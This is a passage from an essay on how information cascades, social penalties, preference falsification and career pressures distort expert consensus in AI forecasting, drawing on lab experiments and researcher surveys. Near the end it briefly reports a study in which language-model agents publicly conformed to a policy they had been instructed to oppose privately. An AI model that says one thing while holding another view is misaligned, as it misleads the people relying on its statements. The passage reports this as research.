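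The order of speaking also matters, even when there is no penalty for disagreeing. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch show that if the best-informed person speaks first, everyone copies that person, and that everyone after the second speaker would be better off if the first were slightly less well informed. If everyone else is right 70% of the time and the first speaker is right 71% of the time, the group is wrong 29% of the time. If the first speaker is right only 69% of the time, the group is wrong only about 20% of the time, because the second speaker then trusts their own signal enough to reveal it.

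A cascade held up by a very small penalty is also easier to break than an ordinary one, because it rests on one person's evidence instead of two people's. A latecomer whose signal is right 80% of the time would speak up against it but would go along with an ordinary cascade. Real penalties can grow, however, from mild disapproval for contradicting one colleague to what may be much worse for contradicting the whole field. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch observe that conformity enforced by sanctions becomes sturdier as more people join, unlike a cascade that rests on information alone.

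### Numbers carry more than a yes or no

Cascades depend on people having few options, according to *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), which reviews thirty years of work on the model. Most AI forecasts are probabilities or years, which give people many options. If researchers state a probability and want the best possible score, each one's number shifts a little with their own evidence, so listeners can work out what that evidence was. For example, after Ada says 70%, Ben says 84% when his signal agrees with hers and 50% when it doesn't. The twenty-fifth researcher's forecast therefore draws on all 25 signals, and it points the wrong way only as often as the private vote does.

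A trivial penalty no longer does any harm either. If Ben believes 50% but says 70% to avoid disagreeing with Ada, his expected Brier score worsens by 0.04, the square of the gap. He will repeat her number despite a contrary signal only if the fixed penalty for departing from it is larger than that. Scoring on a fine scale gives dissent some protection, but the closer Ben's belief is to the consensus, the smaller the penalty needed to make him copy it.

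The protection fails if people can't use the whole scale. In an example from the 2021 review, forecasters may say anything from 0 to 75% but nothing higher. Once the evidence for an event is strong enough that no single contrary signal would bring a person's belief below 75%, everybody says 75%, and the forecasts stop responding to evidence. A community in effect imposes the same ceiling if any forecast above 75% makes the forecaster look like a crank. Rounding does similar damage, as do questions that sort people into camps.

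### Laboratory tests of cascades

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the basic model with real money. In each session, six people had to guess which of two urns the experimenters had picked. One urn held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other held the reverse. Participants took turns drawing a ball in private, which pointed to the correct urn two times in three, and then announcing a guess. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which earlier guesses favored one urn strongly enough to start one. Some of those cascades settled on the wrong urn, and people joined them even though their own ball pointed to the other one.

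People copy less than the theory says they should, however. Georg Weizsäcker pooled 13 such experiments in 2010 and found that the average participant went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded two to one. A perfectly rational player would need only better than even odds. March and Ziegelmeyer (2016), in *Altruistic Observational Learning*, suggest that people hold to their own signals partly out of generosity. They ran two sequences of guesses side by side and showed later participants only the guesses from one of them. When the case for copying was only moderately strong, people whose guesses were visible went against their own signals significantly less often than people whose guesses were hidden. The visible participants seem to have understood that an honest guess would help whoever came next, and their guesses accumulated more information as the sequences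 grew longer. This is encouraging for the accuracy of groups, but participants had only one euro at stake and did not risk their jobs.

Hung and Plott's *Information Cascades* (2001) came closest to testing a social penalty. It repeated Anderson and Holt's experiment, then changed what participants were paid for. When they earned more for matching the majority's decision than for being correct, substantial cascades appeared. When everyone's pay depended on whether the majority was right, cascades became much rarer, because each person had a reason to reveal their own signal. The experiment rewarded matching rather than punishing dissent, but the two work the same way in the model.

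### Do people forecast better after seeing others' estimates?

Experiments with numerical estimates have produced seemingly contradictory results. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, had 144 students in Zurich estimate quantities such as Switzerland's population density, in groups of twelve. Each student answered each question five times. Between rounds, some saw no one else's answers, some saw the group's average and some saw every individual estimate. The students who saw others' answers moved closer together, but their collective error did not improve. As the range of answers shrank, the truth tended to end up near its edge or outside it. The students also grew more confident as they converged, though they had no better reason to be. An outsider who trusted such a group's narrow range of confident answers would be worse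 off.

*Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reports a more encouraging result from 1,360 people recruited online, in groups of 40. Participants answered an estimation question alone and then revised their answers twice. In decentralised groups, everyone had the same small number of contacts and saw their average answer. In centralised groups, everyone saw the answer of the same central person. Social influence improved both the individual estimates and the group's average in decentralised groups, while centralised groups were more likely to get worse. *On the graph theory of majority illusions* cites later studies in which contact through decentralised networks also reduced people's biases about climate change and the risks of smoking.

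In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2020) studied Estimize, a website where users predict companies' earnings and which recorded how many earlier forecasts each user viewed before making one. The more forecasts users viewed, the less weight they gave their own information. Their individual forecasts became more accurate, but the average of all the forecasts became less accurate. Users chose how many forecasts to view, so this pattern might have reflected differences between users. Da and Huang therefore worked with the site to hide earlier forecasts for randomly selected stocks and users, and the independent forecasts again produced a more accurate average. In November 2015 Estimize stopped showing users the earlier forecasts until they had made their own.

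Understanding what moves a group's average reconciles these findings. Suppose five people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. Their first answers are 95, 75, 70, 60 and 50, which average 70.

| What people do after seeing the others' answers | New average |
|---|---|
| Everyone moves halfway to the average | 70 |
| Everyone does so except the person who said 95 | 72.5 |
| Only the person who said 95 does so | 67.5 |
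| The other four move halfway to the person who said 50 | 60 |
| The other four move halfway to the person who said 95 | 82.5 |

In the first row, everybody gives way equally, which is roughly what Lorenz and colleagues saw. The average improves if people with more accurate first answers revise them less, as happened in Becker, Brackbill and Centola's decentralised groups. The two bottom rows show that a group that listens mainly to one person moves toward that person's view, which can make the group's average better or worse.

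A social penalty makes the middle row more likely. The penalty falls on the person whose forecast is furthest from the others, who in this example is the best informed.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of a network's shape depends on how people's first estimates are spread around the truth, so the same centralised network can help on one question and hurt on another. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* adds that groups gain more from influence when they start further from the truth, and calls it an open question whether influence helps forecasting in general. According to *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions*, selecting the predictions of people who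 resist social influence has improved collective accuracy.

Many of Da and Huang's users, unlike the participants in the laboratory groups, had seen others' forecasts before making any of their own. A simple case reproduces Da and Huang's result. Five forecasters take turns, each with an equally good signal, and each honestly reports the average of their own signal and those revealed by earlier forecasts. Individual forecasts improve with each turn. If the expected squared error of a single signal is 1, the average error of the five forecasts is 0.46, compared with 1 if everyone had forecast without seeing the others' forecasts. But the error of the group's mean is 0.31, compared with 0.20 if everyone had forecast independently. The first person's signal enters all five forecasts and gets 46% of the weight in the mean, while the last person's gets 4%.

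No information is lost in this example. The fifth forecast alone has an error of 0.20 because it already includes everything the earlier forecasters knew, so a reader who knew the order of the forecasts could ignore the first four. The mistake is averaging the forecasts as if they were independent. Readers can easily make it when a survey prints a single average or a newspaper reports that most experts agree.

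### How closely AI forecasting fits

Unlike Ada and Ben, AI forecasters usually publish their reasons. If researchers can inspect the evidence itself, they can combine it properly and no cascade needs to form. Many AI forecasts are also numbers, which reveal more than a yes or no, and a new AI system's abilities provide the kind of public evidence that breaks cascades. Hirshleifer and Teoh think it more plausible that copying slows learning, sometimes for long periods, than that it blocks learning forever. The same seems likely for AI, at least for forecasts that events soon test, but events won't test a forecast about 2050 for decades.

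The model fits better when people must choose between a few options. A doctoral student deciding whether to work on neural networks, or a professor deciding whether a prediction of human-level AI deserves a reply, has to pick one option however unsure they are, and observers don't see their doubts. Banerjee mentions academics who pick a topic because it is "hot" as an example of the behaviour he models. This copying can make a field look much more certain than its members are, even when nobody is under pressure to conform. Small penalties do the most harm in such choices because many people are close to undecided.

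AI forecasting resembles the centralised groups because a few prominent people influence many others. A junior researcher who changed her estimate after Hinton and Bengio changed their minds about human-level AI was being reasonable, since they know a great deal. But if five hundred researchers do the same, a survey that counts them as five hundred new believers reflects the evidence of two people, plus whatever the five hundred already knew. The same was true when the most respected people in the field were dismissive of human-level AI.

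Even a private vote is less accurate when the voters have read the same things. The 1.75% error rate assumes 25 independent signals. Suppose instead that the 25 researchers take their views from five independent reports, each read by five of them and right 70% of the time. The majority is then wrong 16% of the time, slightly more often than in the ordinary cascade, even though nobody copies a colleague or fears a penalty. If all 25 rely on one report, the error rate is 30%, the same as with a penalty. Hiding earlier forecasts, as Estimize did, can't remove this overlap.

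When reading overlaps this much, someone with a different source helps the group more than someone who agrees. In the example with five reports, a hundred more readers of the same reports would leave the error at 16%, while two more independent reports, given equal weight with the others, would cut it to under 13%. People who rely on unusual sources are also more likely to make unusual forecasts, so a community that penalises distance from the consensus will tend to put pressure on the people whose evidence it lacks.

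## Staying silent and misjudging what colleagues think

A researcher who expects ridicule for her forecast can avoid it by saying nothing, or by agreeing aloud with a consensus she privately rejects. Her colleagues lose her evidence, as they do when she copies them. They may also wrongly conclude that she agrees with them, because they can't tell a silent dissenter from someone who agrees. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for misrepresenting one's private view in public because of social pressure. He treats a person's private view as the one they would express in a secret ballot.

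Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used the idea to explain some major failures of forecasting. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study judged the Shah's position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini was publicly declaring that the Shah was finished, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would survive. Early in 1917, Lenin predicted in a speech in Switzerland that people his age would not live to see the Russian Revolution, which began weeks later. These people were well informed and badly wanted to be right. Kuran argues that they couldn't see how much opposition there was because the regimes' opponents were hiding it from one another as well as from the police. *Now out of Never* (1991) explains the surprise of the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe the same way.

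### When dissenters speak up

In Kuran's model, a person deciding what to say in public weighs reputation against integrity. People who take the same side reward one another with company and support, so a position brings greater rewards the more people openly hold it. Saying something you don't believe sacrifices integrity, and the loss grows the further the statement is from your real view. People don't consider their effect on the outcome, because one voice among many hardly changes it, just as one more forecast hardly moves a large field's average.

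A simplified version with invented payoffs gives each person a threshold. Suppose a statement earns reputation equal to the share of colleagues who openly say the same thing, and integrity is worth up to c. Let x be the person's private view, from 0 for complete agreement with the consensus to 1 for complete rejection. She will dissent openly once the share of colleagues doing so exceeds

1/2 − c(x − 1/2)

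If c is 0.6, someone who rejects the consensus completely speaks once 20% of colleagues have, and someone with x at 0.75 waits for 35%. If c is zero, everyone waits until half have spoken, whatever they believe. Kuran includes integrity because people in Iran didn't all switch at the same point. Many of the Shah's supporters changed sides as he weakened, but at different times, and some held out at great risk even after he had gone. A social penalty on dissent raises everyone's threshold, in this version by half the size of the penalty.

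Small differences in dissenters' thresholds, meaning how many people must speak before they will, can produce very large differences in how many of them speak. Suppose ten dissenters have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The first speaks unprompted, the second follows, and eventually all ten speak. If the second person's threshold is 2 instead of 1, only the first speaks, because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to have spoken.

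| Thresholds of the ten dissenters | How many of them speak |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, after one outsider has spoken | 10 |

All ten hold the same private opinion in every row. A penalty that makes each of them only slightly more cautious, as in the fourth row, silences them all because the one person who was willing to speak first no longer is. The instability is not limited to the special case in the first row. If each dissenter draws a threshold at random from 0 to 9, nobody speaks 35% of the time and all ten speak 24% of the time. Either result is more likely than any single number of speakers in between.

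Suppose these ten work in a field of a hundred. The other ninety put the chance of some AI milestone at 10%, and the dissenters privately put it at 60% but say 10% when they conform. The field's average forecast is 10.5% if one dissenter speaks and 15% if all ten do. An average that looked settled can therefore jump by 4.5 points because one more person spoke up, even though nobody has learned anything about AI or changed their mind.

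Kuran distinguishes events that make such a shift possible from those that start it. Private views turning against the status quo can only make it possible. In one of his examples, a fifth of the population privately favours the opposition as strongly as possible, yet nobody changes their public position. The shift begins when people discover how much hidden support there is, or when the rewards for speaking change. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) turned Kuran's theory into a computer model to study why such political cascades are possible but rare.

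Kuran compares the tension inside people who hide their views to Thomas Kuhn's account of science, in which facts that the reigning theory can't explain trouble individual scientists until a scientific revolution becomes possible. The recent shift in the AI consensus toward Shane Legg's 2011 forecast may have happened this way. But a field whose members all said what they thought would also have moved quickly, because new AI systems gave everybody the same evidence at about the same time. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know what people privately thought before the shift. Later recollections are poor evidence of that. Kuran points out that after a revolution almost any writer can assemble an explanation that makes it look inevitable.

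Preference falsification can also shift from one side to the other. Some of the people cheering Khomeini in 1979 had privately preferred the Shah. In a field where most people have come to expect fast progress, those who expect slow progress may be the ones who keep quiet.

Forecasters differ from Kuran's citizens in two ways. Kuran assumes that no one benefits from taking a position between the two parties, because parties treat independent thinkers harshly. A forecaster who believes 60% can say 30%, so she may shade her forecast instead of hiding it. Kuran also takes private views as given, whereas a sensible forecaster adjusts hers to what colleagues seem to believe. That makes silence more damaging in forecasting. If the ten dissenters take their colleagues' silence for informed disagreement, each has reason to lower her estimate from 60%, and a secret ballot a few years later would no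 longer find their original view.

### Enforcing a view that hardly anyone holds

In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group misjudge what most other members think. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, give the well-known example of a university where most students were less comfortable with heavy drinking than they believed other students to be. They distinguish this from the copying that produces a cascade, in which people think that others know better. People in pluralistic ignorance instead hide their own view because they think the others sincerely disagree with it. In principle the situation should collapse as soon as somebody reveals what people really think, and Willer and colleagues wanted to know why it often doesn't.

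They suspected that people who have conformed then punish dissenters to look sincere, so they asked 76 students to grade an academic essay supposedly written by a Harvard philosopher. The essay was actually a passage from a hoax article that the physicist Alan Sokal had written to be unintelligible. Students who graded it in private gave it an average between a C and a D, while those who graded it after four simulated participants had praised it gave it about a B− on average. A simulated sixth participant then gave the essay low marks, and the students graded the other participants' skill as judges. Students who had praised the essay gave the dissenter lower marks than the four who agreed with them when they graded in public, but about the same marks when they graded in private.

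If AI researchers behave like these students, some of the people who deride a forecast privately find it plausible, and fewer people disagree with it than the derision suggests. The students were strangers with little at stake, though, and they could conform without harming their own work. Their uncertainty also seems to have made them more likely to conform. In a small pilot of a similar experiment, simulated participants praised a wine that the experimenters had spoiled with vinegar, and the real participants rejected the consensus because it was so plainly wrong. Few forecasts about AI twenty years from now are plainly wrong, so social pressure probably affects judgments of them more than it affected judgments of the wine.

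### What watching ridicule does to the audience

Ridicule might influence many more people than it targets, because colleagues see it happen. The psychologists Leslie Janes and James Olson tested this in two experiments published in 2000, which they recount in *Is It You or Is It Me?* (2010). They called the effect "jeer pressure".

In the first experiment, participants watched an eight-minute video of a stand-up comedian. One version had jokes that ridiculed another person, one had the comedian tell the same jokes about themselves, and one had jokes with no target. The participants then rated how funny four cartoons were, on a sheet that already showed ratings supposedly from previous participants. Janes and Olson had made up those ratings and given the funniest cartoons the lowest scores. People who had watched the comedian ridicule someone else gave ratings closer to the false ones than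 people in the other two groups, who didn't differ from each other. The people who had watched someone else being ridiculed also showed more fear of failure in a ring-toss game, where they tended to stand either so close that they could hardly miss or so far away that missing was excusable.

The second experiment replaced the comedian with a lesson on changing a bicycle tyre, in which an assistant mocked the instructor's mistakes or the instructor mocked his own. As before, watching the assistant mock the instructor increased conformity and fear of failure. It also made people quicker to recognise words such as "humiliated". This heightened awareness of rejection statistically accounted for the fear of failure but not for the conformity. Janes and Olson suggest that participants may have conformed simply to avoid standing out.

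The result is more striking because the ridicule was so mild. It was on video, it had nothing to do with cartoons, and nobody in the room was going to mock the participants. A junior researcher who sees a senior colleague laugh at a prediction has more to worry about. On the other hand, the participants had no expertise in rating cartoons and no stake in the answer, so they had little reason not to move toward the crowd. An expert has reasons for her forecast, and perhaps is known for having said something similar last year. Janes and Olson also measured conformity within minutes of the video, whereas a forecaster has weeks to regain her confidence. The experiments make it plausible that ridicule affects onlookers, but they don't measure how large the effect would be among experts.

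Ridicule also doesn't always make people do worse. Janes and Olson describe a 1981 study of a university course in which some students received a handout with cartoons mocking people who skipped the reading. Those students later did better on a surprise quiz than students whose handout contained plain insults or a gentle reminder. The mockery pushed them toward better behaviour, and mocking baseless forecasts might do the same.

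### Measuring what AI researchers think their colleagues think

If AI researchers hide unpopular forecasts, their colleagues should underestimate how common those forecasts are. Researchers can check this with survey meta-questions, which ask respondents to predict how other respondents will answer. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) used them in the NLP Community Metasurvey, a survey of researchers in natural language processing (getting computers to handle human language). The survey ran in May and June 2022, and *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* reports the answers of 327 people who had written at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years.

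One statement was that scaled-up versions of existing techniques, given the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in the field. Only 17% of respondents agreed, but respondents predicted on average that 47% would, the largest gap in the survey. This is evidence against the idea that people who expected fast progress were hiding their views. If they had been, an anonymous survey should have found more of them than their colleagues expected, but it found about a third as many.

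Michael and colleagues suggest that popular discussion of scaling did not reflect what researchers thought. If respondents judged support by how often they heard each side, they must have heard each supporter of the statement more than four times as often as each opponent. That is plausible for 2022, when companies were announcing ever larger language models, but the result is weak evidence about 2010, when predictions of fast progress had fewer powerful supporters.

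Ignorance explains the gap about as well as loudness does. Respondents chose one of five bands, such as 0–20%, and the analysis counted each band as its midpoint. People picking a band at random would average 50%, so they would overestimate any small minority. If some respondents knew the right band for the scaling question and the rest picked at random, an average guess of 47% implies that fewer than one in ten knew. The survey's most confident respondents had the largest average error.

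This also makes the guesses less impressive on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey left respondents to define for themselves. About 58% agreed that AGI should be a significant priority for the field, and 57% that recent work on large models was a significant step toward it. The guesses came close to both figures, and Michael and colleagues conclude that the community knows AGI is controversial. But respondents who knew nothing about their colleagues' views would also have come close by guessing 50%. An accurate average can also hide bad guesses. On whether governments should regulate the field, 41% agreed and the average guess was about right, but 31% of respondents guessed that support was below 20%.

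Sceptics of scaling may have kept quiet. Respondents expected about half to disagree with the statement about scaling, but 83% did. They predicted that 58% would think the field focused too much on scale, and 72% did. On a separate question, 67% agreed that most research in the field was of dubious scientific value, 19 points more than respondents predicted. Michael and colleagues think that critics may be reluctant to say this publicly, or that people may see the outspoken critics as less typical than they are.

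A large gap between predicted and actual opinion can arise without fear, though. Respondents predicted that 53% would want the field to draw more on neighbouring sciences such as linguistics, but 82% did. It seems unlikely that anyone would be punished for saying so. Michael and colleagues suggest that many researchers like the idea but don't know how to get results from it, so little such work appears in print. Researchers seem to infer their colleagues' opinions partly from what gets published, which depends on what people can do as well as what they believe in.

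The 327 authors who responded were only about 5% of those eligible. Of these respondents, 37% had heard about the survey through Twitter and 73% were academics. The sample could misrepresent the field, but only a very large bias could explain the scaling result. For the true figure to be 47%, about 49% of the people who didn't respond would have to agree with the statement, nearly three times the share among respondents.

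### Forecasts about conscious AI

Caviola and Saad (2025) found a gap in the opposite direction when they surveyed 67 experts in February and March 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds*. They asked how likely it was that people would create a digital mind, meaning a computer system capable of subjective experience, by 2040. They also asked each expert to predict the median answer in their own group, and paid them partly according to how accurate the prediction was. On average, the 18 experts in AI research and policy predicted a median of 32%, but the actual median was 50%. We would expect this gap if some experts kept bold forecasts to themselves.

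Caviola and Saad list social or professional pressure against short timelines as one possible explanation, alongside several that involve no pressure. The experts may have been more confident than their peers because they thought they had special insight. They may have thought other people too conservative in general. Or the survey may have attracted people who consider digital minds likely, and the respondents failed to allow for this. This last explanation is a serious possibility, since Caviola and Saad recruited through research groups and professional contacts interested in the subject. An AI researcher asked about "experts in your group" may well have thought of typical conference attendees and judged their views correctly.

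The other groups' answers also weaken the case for social pressure. Seven professional forecasters predicted about 30% for their peers, when the median was 15%. Philosophers and other academics predicted 33% and were nearly right. Four of the five groups had average predictions between 30% and 34%, although the medians they were trying to predict ranged from 15% to 50%. This pattern would appear if people had little idea what their own group thought and guessed about one in three. The AI experts would then have missed by 18 points because their group was unusual, whether or not anyone in it was afraid to speak.

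A larger survey reversed the result again. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely it was that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and 269 of them also predicted the median answer among AI researchers. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports an actual median of 25% and an average prediction of 44%. When researchers were asked instead for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, the actual median was 2050 and the average prediction was 2074, so they now seemed to think their colleagues expected slower progress than they actually did. But a few very late dates can raise an average a lot, and the median prediction was exactly 2050. Dreksler and colleagues say that the wording of the question may be responsible for the results, and can't rule out that beliefs on this topic are peculiar in some way.

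| Survey and respondents | Question | Actual answer | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, NLP authors | Scaling solves practically any important problem | 17% agree | 47% |
| Michael and colleagues, NLP authors | The field focuses too much on scale | 72% agree | 58% |
| Caviola and Saad, AI research and policy experts | Digital minds by 2040 | median 50% | 32% |
| Caviola and Saad, digital minds researchers | Digital minds by 2040 | median 50.5% | 42% |
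| Caviola and Saad, professional forecasters | Digital minds by 2040 | median 15% | 30% |
| *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, AI researchers | AI with subjective experience by 2034 | median 25% | 44% |

The actual answers ranged from 15% to 72%, but the predictions only from 30% to 58%. Researchers overestimated support for the bold view when few colleagues held it and underestimated it when many did, as people do when they don't know and guess a moderate number. The evidence fits that explanation better than the idea that the field systematically suppresses forecasts of fast progress. It is also only loosely relevant to forecasts of what AI will be able to do, because two of the three surveys asked about consciousness, where researchers might fear looking foolish for quite different reasons.

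People may misjudge what their colleagues think because of preference falsification, in which colleagues hide their real views. But loud minorities, unrepresentative samples and ignorance can also cause these misjudgments. To show falsification, a survey would have to compare what the same people say under their own names with what they say anonymously.

Simulations avoid the problem, because whoever runs them decides what the participants privately think. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reports discussions among AI agents in which 80% of the agents had instructions to oppose a policy privately. After a discussion in which many of them went along with the policy, the researchers asked the dissenting agents what share of the group opposed it. Agents running on GPT-4o-mini, which conformed least of the three models tested, estimated 66% on average, and those running on GPT-4o estimated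 49%. (The figures for the third model, Kimi-K2.7, are inconsistent, with an average estimate of 42% but almost no estimates below 50%.) Silence can apparently produce misjudgment without any of the other causes, but these results don't show whether human researchers go silent as readily as language models do.

Researchers face name-calling from both sides of the AI risk debate. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, observes that the online debate has started to turn tribal, with labels such as "doomer" and "accelerationist". Of the 111 AI experts in Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth therefore agreed with both statements, a position that neither label describes. Field asked the experts about their own views, not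 their colleagues', so the answers don't show whether those who agreed with both statements knew how many others did.

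## Careers, reviewing and funding

A field's consensus forecast can change even if no one in it changes their mind, because people join and leave. Suppose 100 researchers disagree about whether AI will pass some milestone within twenty years. Twenty dissenters put the chance at 60% and the other eighty put it at 10%, so the average forecast is 20%. Reviewers reject more of the dissenters' papers and departments hire fewer of their students, so 10% of the dissenters leave each year, compared with 3% of everyone else.

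If nobody joins, 20 × 0.9¹⁰ = 7.0 dissenters remain after ten years, along with 80 × 0.97¹⁰ = 59.0 of the others. The dissenters' share falls from 20% to 10.6%, and the average forecast falls from 20% to 15.3%. Someone comparing surveys from the two years might wrongly conclude that new evidence had made researchers more sceptical.

The dissenters' share falls because the two groups leave at different rates. If everyone left at 10% a year, the field would lose almost two thirds of its members over ten years, but the dissenters' share would stay at 20%. If the field replaces everyone who leaves and a fifth of the recruits are dissenters, the share falls more slowly, to 12.3% after ten years, and eventually settles at 7%. If it recruits only people who hold the consensus, the share reaches 7% within ten years.

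The departures raise the squared error of the average forecast from 0.64 to 0.72 if the milestone arrives, and lower it from 0.04 to 0.02 if it doesn't. Either way, departures are harder to correct for than silence, because an anonymous survey can recover the views of people who keep quiet but doesn't reach people who have left.

Researchers could detect this kind of change by following the same people from one survey to the next. If individual forecasts hold steady while the average moves, the membership has changed. Researchers would still need to know why people left, since some may leave an unpopular approach because it isn't working. Stock analysts remain the clearest case of a penalty, because inexperienced analysts lost jobs over bold forecasts even when they were as accurate as their colleagues.

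### Dividing researchers between rival methods

People who leave also take their future work with them, and in research that work often produces the evidence that would settle the disagreement. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked how a community should divide its members between a promising method and a less promising one. He imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or guess and build models, and everyone agrees that X-rays offer the better chance. Each chemist sensibly chooses X-rays, but in the story only guessing and building models would have succeeded, so they never find the structure.

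Kitcher assumes that a method's chance of success rises with the number of people working on it, quickly at first and then more slowly:

chance of success with n researchers = p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the chance that the method would succeed with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly its chance of success rises as more people work on it. To keep the algebra simple, he assumes that at most one of the two methods can work. If there are N researchers, the community does best by assigning (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/(2k) of them to the better method.

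With 100 researchers, a p of 0.6 for the better method and 0.3 for the other, and a k of 0.05, the formula assigns 57 people to the better method and 43 to the other. This split gives the community an 83% chance of success, compared with 60% if everyone used the better method.

Kitcher showed that selfish researchers can come close to this division without anyone directing them. Suppose whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be the winner. Each person's chance of winning is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. As more people use the more promising method, some can improve their chances by switching to the other. In the example, they stop switching when 28 people are using the less promising method.

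Kitcher's model has no social penalty, but one is easy to add by assuming that success with the unpopular method earns a smaller prize.

| How the 100 researchers choose | On the better method | On the other | Community's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the better method | 100 | 0 | 60% |
| Best possible division | 57 | 43 | 83% |
| Everyone wants the prize | 72 | 28 | 81% |
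| Half the prize for the unpopular method | 93 | 7 | 68% |
| Less than 40% of the prize for the unpopular method | 100 | 0 | 60% |

In this example, halving the reward for the unpopular method drives away three quarters of the people who would have worked on it, even though no forecast is wrong and everyone agrees on the odds. Kitcher distinguishes believing a theory from pursuing it, and argues that a community needs variety in what its members pursue. A researcher can believe that a method will probably fail and still work on it. A community that mocks people for working on such methods therefore loses evidence, even if it tolerates every opinion.

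Some methods achieve almost nothing until enough people work on them. If each method needs 20 people to reach its full potential and makes slow progress at first, Kitcher's second formula gives one person who abandons the better method about a 0.2% chance of the prize, compared with 0.6% for staying, so nobody moves. But if the head of a laboratory moves five people at once, each has about a 0.9% chance. Others then have reason to follow until about a third of the field has moved, and the community's chance rises from 60% to 90%. Kitcher concludes that a little autocracy in laboratories can make a field more flexible.

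The researchers in these examples know each method's odds and how many people are using it, which Kitcher admits is an idealisation. In *Robustness and idealization in models of cognitive labor* (2010), Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg used simulations to test this assumption and found that the results don't hold under weaker ones and can even reverse. I wouldn't rely on prize-seeking alone to keep people working on an unpopular method, but the case for having some people do so doesn't depend on how they came to it.

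### Learning the odds by trying

Zollman (2007) modeled researchers who have to find out which method is better by using them. He found that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model and tests how far the finding extends.

In the simulation, an established method succeeds half the time. A new one succeeds 50.1% of the time, but the researchers know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each starts with a random degree of belief that the new method is better and uses it only if that belief is above 50%. Those who use it make 1,000 attempts in each round and report the number of successes to their contacts. Everyone then updates by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The simulation ends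 when all are nearly certain that the new method is better, or when nobody uses it any more. In the second case nobody gathers further evidence, so the mistake is permanent.

The two methods are so similar that a batch of 1,000 attempts at the better one produces fewer than 500 successes about 46% of the time. If a researcher is 52% confident in the new method and sees a batch with 485 successes, her confidence drops to 49% and she gives it up. When everyone sees every result, a few such batches can make the whole group give up the method at once. When each researcher hears only from two neighbours, somebody usually doesn't hear about these batches and keeps testing the method long enough to show that they were misleading.

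In this model, researchers who expect the new method to fail don't use it, so if they are wrong, they never find out.

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model at least 10,000 times for each of many settings and found that isolation helps only when learning is hard. With ten researchers, the benefit is under two percentage points if the new method succeeds 51% of the time and vanishes at 52.5%. The benefit also shrinks as groups grow. A hundred researchers who share everything settle on the better method 99.12% of the time, after 20 rounds on average. If each hears only from two neighbours, they always settle on it, but it takes 1,977 rounds.

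Keeping people ignorant is therefore an inefficient way to avoid a premature consensus. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest requiring more evidence to settle a question, or having researchers who stubbornly keep testing both methods. Zollman found in 2010 that strong initial beliefs can stop a group from settling too soon, though a group that is both stubborn and poorly connected may never agree. Across these models, a community needs some disagreement for a while. A penalty for dissent is most likely to drive out the stubborn people who supply that disagreement.

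Zollman's historical example was stomach ulcers. In 1954, a large study by the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer found no bacteria in the stomach, and researchers supposedly abandoned the correct theory that bacteria cause ulcers because the study was so widely read. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, examined publications from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the theory. Earlier claims to have found the responsible bacteria had failed to replicate, while treatments that reduced stomach acid seemed to work. Radomski and colleagues add that it may be hard to find any historical case in which sharing results too freely did this kind of harm.

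Sharing can also correct a mistake, depending on what people share. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated sixteen researchers choosing between two theories of burning. Eight saw whether a burning substance gained mass, which distinguished the theories. The other eight saw only how much gas it took up, which didn't. When the groups exchanged only what each theory predicted, they came to favour different theories. When they also exchanged how strongly they favoured each theory, both chose the correct one. Forecasters may similarly fail to learn from each other if they share their numbers without saying how well the evidence supports the explanations behind them.

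### Neural networks and *Perceptrons*

Neural networks are AI's main example of a method that a field abandoned and later embraced. They consist of many simple connected units and learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections. Their rival was symbolic AI, which programs computers to manipulate symbols by rules. In the usual story, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ended research on neural networks in 1969 with *Perceptrons*, a book that proved how little the networks could do.

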